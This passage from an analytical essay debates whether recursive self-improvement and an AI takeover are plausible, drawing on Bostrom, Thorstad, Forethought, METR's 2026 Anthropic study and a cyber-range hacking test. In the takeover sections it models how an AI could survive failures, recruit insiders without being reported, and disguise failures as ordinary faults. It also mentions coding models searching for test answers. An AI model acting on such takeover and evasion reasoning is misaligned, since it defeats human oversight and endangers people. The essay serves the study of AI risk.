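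Bostrom considers a model in which recalcitrance is 1/I, so that *g* is −1. He assumes that a roughly constant human effort has been doubling the system's capacity every 18 months, in line with Moore's law (the historical doubling of computer hardware about every two years) and advances in software. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before, so if the effort stays the same, each unit must take half as much of it. Once the system adds its own effort to the researchers', each doubling takes less time than the last. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

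### Benthall's four limits on prediction

Benthall did not want to leave recalcitrance as a guess, so he looked at one ability that nearly every plan requires, which is prediction. He models a predictor with Bayes' rule:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H), the prior, is how probable a hypothesis H seems before we see the data D. P(D | H) is how probable the data would be if H were true, and P(D) is how probable they are overall.

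Suppose a gambler thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a coin has two heads, and then sees it land heads five times in a row. A fair coin does that one time in 32, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of two heads to 24 percent. Ten heads in a row would raise it to 91 percent. A gambler who started at 20 percent would be at 89 percent after five.

A system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from a better prior or getting better data. Benthall argues that each of these either has a limit or depends on something outside the system.

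No system can be more accurate than an exact calculation, but this limit slows improvement only when a system is close to it. With a realistic number of hypotheses, the exact calculation requires a sum far too long for any computer, so real systems use rough approximations. Benthall's argument doesn't show how much better those approximations could become.

The hardware a system runs on limits its speed. This limit holds for a program that can't get more hardware, but Omohundro's chess robot would want money to buy more, and a program with money can rent computers within minutes. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that AI could speed up chip design and chip production as well as software development. These feedback loops would be slower for chips because factories take a long time to build, but they would raise the limit that Benthall treats as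 fixed.

Benthall thinks a system cannot improve its prior at all. The prior is by definition what the system believes before it learns from data, so any intelligent reason for changing it would have to come from data. The argument is correct given that definition. In practice, however, a learning method's built-in way of generalizing acts much like a prior, and engineers often replace learning methods. An AI could try a hundred of them on data it already has and keep the one that needs the fewest examples. A strict Bayesian would say the AI had only learned from data under some broader prior, but the AI would still predict much better than before.

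Benthall says that a system can't gather data on its own, because it has to interact with the world to get them. He sets no limit for data, and says the difficulty of getting them depends on the environment. That seems right, and the difficulty varies a great deal. A program that writes code can test it immediately by running it, and so can produce its own data as fast as its computers allow, but a program studying how a drug affects people over ten years has to wait for the results.

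The limits Benthall describes would stop a system with fixed hardware and no new data from thinking its way to superintelligence, but the system SIAI feared can buy things and run experiments. Benthall accepts that more hardware and data could keep an AI improving, though he expects them to become harder to find. He calls his case "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, but still advises people worried about AI to focus elsewhere.

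### What the history of technology suggests

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case for rising recalcitrance. He disputes the claim that AI will go through a long period of accelerating growth until it is far more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest take longer to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

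Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of a program's running time is eliminated but the rest can't be reduced, the program becomes only ten times faster. New hardware requires mines, factories and energy, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Even exponential growth may be too slow to count as an explosion, since something that doubles every two years takes 20 years to grow a thousandfold. Rapid growth also often stops. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to the world's population that reached infinity in 2026, but population growth has since slowed.

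Defenders of the intelligence explosion have offered fairly thin evidence for it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers build proportionally more intelligent systems. He cited Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person but helped create the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of the field, before anyone had made the easy discoveries.

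Thorstad is less convincing on Bostrom's use of Moore's law. He points out that the research effort needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance was increasing. But at a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over that period, while effort doubled only a little more than four times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors. If I is the number of transistors, *g* is about −0.8, which is close to Bostrom's −1 and still on the explosive side of the boundary.

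Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on his separate claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He notes that the best chips now have 33 million times as many transistors as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey that found exponential increases in computing power but only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modeling underground oil.

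That is good evidence that hardware alone doesn't produce an explosion. "Linear" is harder to interpret here, because chess ratings are logarithmic. A player who leads by 400 rating points can expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and another 400 multiplies those odds by ten again. Progress that is linear in ratings is therefore exponential in odds. Benthall had complained that Bostrom gave no unit for intelligence, and without one nobody can say whether recalcitrance is rising or falling.

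Thorstad accepts that research can go "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge before the diminishing returns become severe, and that might be far enough to matter. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to recent criticism by philosophers, concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that self-improvement could credibly produce changes relevant to safety within a short time.

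### Whether computing power sets a ceiling

The feedback loop could run through many separate systems. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could automate AI research with systems that propose designs, write code, run tests and train other systems. None of them would have to be an agent that rewrites itself. If Drexler is right, progress could become very fast without a machine that protects its goals from change, although people could still use the faster research to build one. The limits Benthall described for a self-contained predictor would also matter less, since a company can supply its systems with hardware and data.

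Economists have since restated the question by asking what happens to a company's research when AI supplies a huge amount of labor but computing power stays fixed. AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, which take computing power, so a million brilliant ones might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, examines this objection with a standard formula from economics:

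Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is computing power, L is research labor and Y is the speed of software progress, each set to 1 today. The weight α measures how much computing power matters at the present mix, and ρ measures how easily labor can replace computing power. If ρ is negative, even unlimited labor alone can't raise the speed above α^(1/ρ).

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. With α at 0.5, software progress could never be more than about six times as fast as it is today. Epoch AI concluded that a software explosion with a bottleneck this strong would end before it had improved efficiency tenfold.

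The ceiling is very sensitive to both α and ρ. Forethought sets α at 0.5 throughout and considers it less important than ρ. The last column below uses an α of 0.2, which would mean that 1 percent more labor currently speeds up progress four times as much as 1 percent more computing power.

| ρ | Maximum speed if α = 0.5 | Maximum speed if α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 5 |
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 56 |
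| −0.2 | 32 | 3,125 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | about 10 million |

Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research, higher than in most studies of the wider economy. Those studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In one survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. When software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can also run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips.

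Skeptics answer that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs matter, and that a laboratory with fixed hardware can't run more of them. Forethought replies that progress in algorithms did not slow down over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of chips. This is a strong reply to the claim that progress depends only on the largest experiments, but it is weaker evidence about fixed hardware, because the total supply of computing power was growing all that time.

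Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on AI research to estimate how well labor replaces computing power. In their main model, labor is a good substitute, so a software explosion could go ahead. In another model, which accounts for the growing computing power that frontier experiments need, labor is almost no substitute. In the formula above, that would mean a very negative ρ and a ceiling barely above today's speed. They warn that data on computing power and wages are limited. Their results do little to settle the dispute, since the answer depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

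Forethought gave a tentative 10 to 40 percent chance of a software explosion despite the bottleneck. It defined an explosion as a gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. The estimate doesn't cover every takeoff that SIAI worried about, since a less dramatic one could also be dangerous. But it gives little support to an argument that needs each step to be about 96 percent likely.

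Computing power isn't the only possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds shortages of data and, if AI can do only part of the research, of human labor. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: the same chips can supply more AI labor, and a smaller share of research tasks can be done only by people. The distinction matters because research tasks depend on one another. If AI wrote code a thousand times faster but people still had to choose every experiment, choosing experiments would soon take up most of the time.

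Training each new generation of models could take months, which would also delay self-improvement. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* accepts that this and the shortage of computing power would slow progress, but finds plausible ways around both. It argues that software research probably yields enough improvement for the loop to overcome diminishing returns. If so, systems that fully automated AI development might produce dramatically better systems within months.

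### What the laboratories measured in 2026

By 2026 AI was doing enough research that outsiders could look for an effect. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, worked at the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI.

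METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. The main evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

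The index measures how quickly models are improving, whatever the cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and it thought other factors had contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Readers can't check that judgment very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from competitors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to messier work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

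Doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in research labor, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study.) Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to rise from two units to four with no faster growth in training compute, better methods would have to contribute three. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding those methods, progress from better methods rises with the square root of labor, so tripling it takes nine times as much labor.

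Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so AI has to supply more and more labor to maintain the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally reported that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That is close to Cotra's figure, but people are not very good at judging their own productivity, and her calculation depends heavily on the square-root assumption.

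It also assumes that Anthropic did not speed up the growth of its computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

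With computing power fixed, doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor. If computing power doubles too, doubling the speed takes only twice as much labor, and Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that finding does not cover computing power for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, the self-improvement loop at Anthropic depends partly on buying or renting more chips, and the supply of chips could slow it.

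Google DeepMind also credits AI with speeding up its work. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times in November that AI systems helping to improve their successors had been a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that these systems help researchers design new models, tune their settings, generate training data and find bugs. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs without people. The company released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. But a company can release models more often without their abilities growing any faster, so the release schedule is weaker evidence of a speed-up than the test scores METR studied.

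METR's estimate for Anthropic shows one increase in speed, but a runaway requires the speed to keep increasing. If METR is right, Thorstad's diminishing returns evidently did not prevent a faster year at Anthropic, but a doubling is a very small part of the growth he doubts. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" only if its pace has doubled and AI could plausibly explain the doubling. The company told investors in its stock market filing that it might soon reach that point, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was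 low.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within a week of METR's report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its past rate. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Even the member who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

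These forecasts don't independently confirm METR's report, because the report was the largest single reason they changed. The group's main model had also just failed a test. Three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of so large a speed-up by November. When Lifland and colleagues keep only the model runs that match the new figure, the middle estimate for the arrival of the superhuman researcher is February 2027. An extrapolation of Anthropic's data on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and one based on employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028.

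One of their simplest methods assumes that progress continues at its recent pace, with no further speedup from automation, and still predicts a superhuman researcher before the end of 2027. By that estimate, AI could pass the best human researchers without runaway self-improvement.

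## Whether a system that makes mistakes could still take over

Even an AI that improved itself rapidly would make mistakes. Loosemore expects a very intelligent AI to know this and therefore listen to its makers. Other critics doubt that anything fallible could complete a takeover, because gaining lasting control over humanity's future against people's wishes would be an enormous project. If they are right, people would have a good chance of stopping an AI with terrible goals, and one step in the argument for the Scary Idea would fail.

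### Why every intelligence has to guess

The AI researcher Monica Anderson published "Problem Solved: Unfriendly AI" in H+ Magazine in December 2010, less than seven weeks after Goertzel's post. She argued that the world is inherently unpredictable, and that this limits how intelligent anything can effectively be. Anderson was then developing her own approach to AI. *The amazing intuitive, understanding a.i.?* (2012), a skeptical blog post, identifies her as the chief executive of the company Syntience. It grants that her ideas aren't outright wrong, but only because AI involves so much philosophy, which offers few answers.

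One of Anderson's maxims is "All intelligences are fallible". In *Experimental Epistemology*, she explains why she thinks guessing is unavoidable. Before people can use an equation, they have to decide which one fits the situation. Real situations are messy, so people must discard whatever seems irrelevant until what remains is simple enough to calculate with. Anderson calls this "Epistemic Reduction". People have no formula for what to discard, so they rely on experience, and she thinks AI researchers should focus on getting machines to do the same.

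For example, a company planning a factory might model wages, demand and the price of steel but leave out a nearby river. If the river floods, the plan fails even though every calculation was correct. A more intelligent planner would probably remember the river, but it would still have to leave something out, and it could not check every omission without adding everything back to the model.

Some systems are also hard to predict even with the right model. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow quickly. Suppose the error doubles every day and forecasts work up to ten days ahead. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast to only about 20 days, because an error that doubles daily grows about a thousandfold in ten days. Another thousandfold improvement would add only ten more days. If human affairs are anything like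 this, a huge advantage in intelligence might bring only a small advantage in foresight.

In the comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a LessWrong post, one reader concludes that no agent can control more than it can predict. Another replies that something one person can't predict at all may be slightly predictable to a system with better information, and that it is hard to know in advance how well a superintelligence would handle chaotic systems.

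The first reader's rule is true in a sense, but control often requires very little prediction. A thermostat keeps a house warm by repeatedly measuring the temperature and responding to each change. If errors double every day, an agent that acts daily and checks the results may need to see only a day or two ahead. But the agent needs enough time and power to correct each error before the damage is permanent.

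Anderson later went much further in *Holistic Principles and AI*, a 2023 episode of the podcast The Futurists, where she argued that AI alignment is trivial and that malevolent behavior must be intentionally programmed. Neither claim follows from the fact that every intelligence is fallible. MIRI's argument doesn't require malevolence, and nobody intentionally programmed the coding models in Gui's tests to look for the answers.

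### Tasks where skill runs out

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill can remove because the outcome is partly random. They think people are already close to this limit at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and at persuading others to act against their own interests. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better at either task than trained people, especially those who work in teams and use simple software.

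If a biased coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and nobody can measure the individual tosses, the best strategy is always to guess heads. Even a superintelligence using this strategy would be wrong 40 percent of the time.

It is hard to know where the limit lies for predicting elections or persuading people. A weather forecaster in 1950 could easily have mistaken the limits of the available instruments for limits set by the weather itself. Experiments can test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is a point in its favor, but even if skilled people all do about equally well, that doesn't show that nothing could do better.

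Even if they are right about the limit, a small advantage can be decisive when an agent can use it many times. On an American roulette wheel, a casino wins an even-money bet 20 times out of 38, or about 53 percent of the time, even though it can't predict any spin. After 100 equal bets, the chance that it is ahead is about two in three. After 10,000, the chance that it is not ahead is less than one in ten million. An AI running thousands of copies of itself could likewise make many small bets, such as trades or attempts to get into computers. But an AI whose plan depended on how one government would react to one emergency couldn't average out its errors.

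Persuasion works similarly. Suppose an AI wants access to a company's computers and only one employee in 500 would agree to help. If it can ask 1,000 people without consequences, it has an 86 percent chance of finding at least one helper. Now suppose each person who refuses has a 1 percent chance of reporting the request, and a report ends the attempt. The AI's chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it is then at most 17 percent, however many people it can ask. The AI is equally persuasive in both cases, but in the second, a refusal can end the attempt.

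### An advantage over opponents who also make mistakes

People who fear a takeover can accept everything Anderson says about fallibility, because a system needs only to do better than its opponents. The best chess programs evidently make mistakes, since they still lose games to newer versions of themselves, but no human can beat them.

An AI that makes mistakes could still defeat people if it makes fewer than they do. In a simple contest, an AI and its human opponents each make one important decision per round, and the contest ends when either side makes a fatal mistake. If the AI makes a fatal mistake in 1 percent of rounds and the humans in 5 percent, the AI wins about 83 percent of the time, although it would certainly make one if the contest went on forever. Halving both error rates leaves its chance of winning at about 83 percent. The chance depends on how the two rates compare, so a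 world that is equally unpredictable for everyone gives people no special protection.

People would start with large advantages over the AI. They control the armies, factories and power stations, and they would only have to keep what they already have, while the AI would be attempting something new. The AI might also have to succeed on its own "first critical try", because a visible failure could lead people to shut down every system like it.

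Some conquerors have succeeded despite terrible mistakes. In 1520 Hernán Cortés lost hundreds of Spanish soldiers, and many more of his local allies, while fleeing the Aztec capital of Tenochtitlan, but he captured the city the following year. He recovered because his allies gave him shelter and thousands of soldiers while smallpox was killing his enemies. Without that help, his mistakes would probably have ended the expedition.

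### A plan with a hundred steps

How much errors matter depends largely on whether a system can recover from them. Consider a plan with 100 steps that must all succeed, where each attempt at a step has a 99 percent chance of success. If a single failure ruins the plan, its chance of success is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or 37 percent. This is the arithmetic behind the intuition that nobody could complete a long and complicated plot.

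Now suppose the system can retry each failed step once without anyone noticing the failure. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens one time in 10,000, and the whole plan succeeds 99 percent of the time.

A more realistic system might try as often as it liked but risk discovery with every failure. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that a failure ends the whole plan. Each attempt leads to success with probability *p*, to the end of the plan with probability (1 − *p*) × *c*, and otherwise to another attempt. The chance of eventually completing the step is therefore

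*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*)

With *p* at 0.99 and *c* at 0.05, the plan has about a 0.9995 chance of surviving each step and a 95 percent chance of surviving all 100. If half of all failures end the plan, it succeeds about 60 percent of the time. The table also shows results for less reliable and more reliable systems.

| After a failure | 90% success per attempt | 99% success per attempt | 99.9% success per attempt |
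|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| One unnoticed retry per step | 37% | 99% | 99.99% |
| Unlimited retries, 5% of failures end the plan | 57% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Unlimited retries, 50% of failures end the plan | 0.4% | 60% | 95% |

A system that fails on one attempt in ten has a 57 percent chance of taking over if it can hide or survive nearly all its failures. A system that fails on only one attempt in a hundred, but can survive only half its failures, has a 60 percent chance. Better security can therefore do as much to prevent a takeover as a large reduction in the AI's ability.

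These calculations assume that the outcome of each attempt is independent of the others. In practice, a system that misunderstands a step may fail at it every time. Suppose that half of the 1 percent failure rate comes from steps the system cannot do at all, and the rest from bad luck. One unnoticed retry per step then raises the plan's chance of success from 37 percent to only 60 percent, instead of 99 percent. Dependence can also help the system. If every step depends on the same assumption, which has a 99 percent chance of being true, and every step works when it is true, the plan has a 99 percent chance of success without any retries.

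The calculations also assume that the system notices its own failures. If it misses an error at step 40, it will base the next 60 steps on a false result. Anderson's argument is most convincing here, because a planner that leaves something important out of its model may get no warning until the plan fails. A fallible system is therefore most dangerous when it can detect its own errors quickly and its opponents can't.

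Some steps may also allow no second attempt. A system might be able to practice breaking into computers in private, but it couldn't openly seize a country's power stations as a rehearsal. If five steps allow only one attempt and each has an 80 percent chance of success, the plan can succeed at most 33 percent of the time, even if the other 95 steps never fail.

A commenter on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a LessWrong post by juggins, suspects that existing data already contain a lot of hidden practical knowledge. If so, a superintelligence might work out how to do some things nobody has done before without further experiments, which would make its first attempts more reliable than a person's.

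The post also suggests that an AI might become cautious and refuse some requests if it gained abilities that it knew could destroy it in ways people don't understand. This caution could prevent a takeover attempt. But a cautious system might also wait until its chances were better, and it would have good reason to prefer methods whose failures looked like ordinary software faults.

### Strange failures and real ability

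*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, argues that intelligence is not a single scale, so an AI's silliest mistakes, by which people often judge its ability, don't show that it could never outwit humanity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no principled way to combine performance across them all into one score.

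Their main example is software that recognizes images. Researchers can alter a picture too slightly for people to notice, yet the software then puts it in a completely wrong category. Critics take this as proof that the software understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that such software consistently responds to real features of the image that people can't see. Humans have blind spots too, and we don't treat optical illusions as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

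An AI could make mistakes that a child would avoid and still be extremely good at the tasks a takeover requires. But opponents can exploit its weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any human. The program found a way to beat KataGo that human players could learn and use. This is encouraging for people who might have to defend themselves against a superintelligence, although the researchers could play KataGo as often as they liked and KataGo didn't learn from its defeats.

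Chilson and Schwitzgebel also apply their argument in reverse, saying that excellent performance on one kind of task doesn't show that a system has broad ability. A takeover might require hacking, persuasion, running factories and predicting how governments will react, and a system could be brilliant at hacking but poor at the rest. It might work with people or other AIs that have the skills it lacks, but that would create more chances to fail and more people who could report it.

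### A test on a simulated company network

The clearest evidence of what current systems can do comes from hacking. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers can safely stage attacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small and weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way to break in.

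Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to hack a network without human help. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing power. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, also succeeded without human help in every run it completed, but an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

The test conditions favored the models. The institute had turned off the safeguards meant to stop them from helping with cyberattacks, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. Thesis9 adds that a setup error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching the network. Twelve runs is also a small sample, since a model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20.

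The absence of defenders in the test matters most for the question of takeover. A model could fail and try something else for hours without anyone disconnecting it, so *c*, the chance in the 100-step plan that a failure ends the attempt, was close to zero. The results are strong evidence that current models can carry out a long plan when they are free to correct their mistakes, but they provide very little evidence about how often the models would succeed against a team that was looking for them.

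The result is still relevant to real networks, since many organizations don't watch theirs closely. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now. But controlling one company's computers is a very small part of controlling the world. The models were also doing what the testers wanted, so the test measured their ability and gave no evidence that they would try to take power for themselves.

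### Whether other AIs could stop it

An AI that attempted a takeover might face other AIs as well as people. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that humanity can survive a superintelligence with bad goals, because the harm an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. He gives the example of North Korea, which has an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs. If the country had been sent 200 years into the past, it might have ruled the world, but today it is isolated and ranks 178th in wealth per person.

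Barak pictures the world's computing power as divided among attackers, defenders and neutral businesses. Societies stay fairly safe today because they spend far more on policing and defense than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attacks. Superintelligence would make both sides more effective. The ratio of defense to attack needed for safety might change, but Barak expects people to remain reasonably safe as long as the defenders have a large enough advantage.

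He also expects very large attacks to be disproportionately difficult. Killing a thousand people in one attack, for instance, is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones, and killing everyone would be harder still. He doubts that a lack of intelligence usually holds attackers back. In his view, the attackers at Pearl Harbor and on September 11 might have called off their plans if they had better predicted the consequences, which mostly did not serve their aims.

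Detection is central to Barak's approach. He recalls a colleague's remark that burglars stay away from a house because of its alarm, not its lock. An attacker has to get past an AI's refusal of dangerous requests only once, but if the company also looks for suspicious activity, the attacker has to escape notice every time. If each action has a 1 percent chance of being detected, the attacker has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 actions unnoticed and a 5 percent chance of getting through 300.

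Defenders also have to act on what they find, and they can be slow to do so. Barak himself mentions MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Experts knew of weaknesses in it by 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Superintelligent defenders could find such weaknesses much sooner, but people would still have to make the repairs or let the defenders make them.

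Barak accepts that a superintelligence with no rivals would succeed if it wanted to destroy humanity. A hard takeoff could create that situation by putting one system far ahead of the rest. His argument is therefore much stronger if several companies and countries progress at roughly the same pace.

The defenders also have to be on humanity's side. Anyone who accepts MIRI's account of training would expect all the leading systems to have the wrong goals, and adding more of them would help only if those goals made them useful opponents of one another. Even well-behaved defenders might share the same weaknesses. Suppose ten systems watch a network and each misses 30 percent of intrusions. If their mistakes are independent, an intrusion gets past all ten about six times in a million. If they are copies of one model, they may all miss the same intrusions, and the failure rate could stay near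 30 percent. Several different kinds of AI would therefore make a safer defense than many copies of the best one.

Barak says that a superintelligence with bad goals could still do massive harm, and that human survival depends on the world it operates in and on what other superintelligences are doing. This challenges the claim that one badly designed superintelligence would almost certainly end the human race, but only if well-behaved systems keep their lead.

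### Serious harm without a takeover

An AI could fail to take over and still cause a disaster. An attempt that people stopped after 60 of its 100 steps might already have shut down hospitals or started a war. Destroying things is usually easier than controlling them, so a system might be able to kill millions of people long before it could run a world without humans.

Fallible people have done serious harm when their early failures went unnoticed. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but it used a harmless strain. Nobody understood what had happened, so the cult was able to try again. In 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, killing more than a dozen people, and the authorities discovered the anthrax release only after this attack. The cult never came close to its larger aims.

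Mistakes can also make a system more destructive than anyone intended. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake the answer to keep it out, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and thousands of computers accumulated so many copies that they became unusable. If Morris had chosen a lower rate, the program would have spread more quietly and done much less damage.

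## Whether failures would look like a wrong goal or like accidents

MIRI fears a machine that, like the chess engine Stockfish, changes its plans but never its goal. If the goal is wrong, the machine does more harm the better it pursues it. Many critics of the Scary Idea expect AI to fail more like tired night-shift workers, one of whom misreads a gauge while another forgets a valve. Such accidents can kill people, but scattered mistakes don't build on one another as a takeover would require. Backups and second opinions also work much better against carelessness than against a system that steadily works around them.

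### The hot mess conjecture

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in a March 2023 blog post that the smarter an agent is, "the less coherent its behavior tends to be". He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He argued that acting only to maximize one utility function is a very strong constraint on behavior, and that it should be harder for more intelligent systems to satisfy because they are more complex.

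His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them together listed 60 entities: machine learning models, living things, famous people and human institutions. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal explains what the entity does. Nobody knew the hypothesis or ranked both qualities. In every category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence.

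The survey records the impressions of 11 raters, and it may show only that simple things are easier to describe. It is also weak evidence about danger. A commenter on a later LessWrong critique accepts that a nematode may be more coherent than a human, but points out that a young civilization of orcas would still be much safer living next to the nematode than next to the human.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

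Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues then looked for the pattern in AI systems themselves. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, published in January, divide a system's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the target. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

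error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose the target is 0. A system that always answers 2 has the same mean squared error as one that answers +2 or −2 equally often, but the first always errs in the same direction, while the second's errors average to zero. The table adds two more systems.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
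| +2 or −2, equally often | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 or 3, equally often | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| +0.1 or −0.1, equally often | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The last system is almost perfect, yet it gets the highest possible score for error-incoherence, because the score ignores how large the errors are.

Averaging any number of answers from the first system still gives 2, but averaging ten independent answers from the second reduces its error from 4 to 0.4. Hägele and colleagues saw the same effect when they combined up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini. They add that this remedy is often impractical for a system acting in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again.

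Multiple-choice answers such as A and C can't be averaged, so for those questions the researchers use a version of the formula that works with the probability of each option. For coding tasks, they record which of a project's tests each attempt passes, and the target is to pass all of them.

### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

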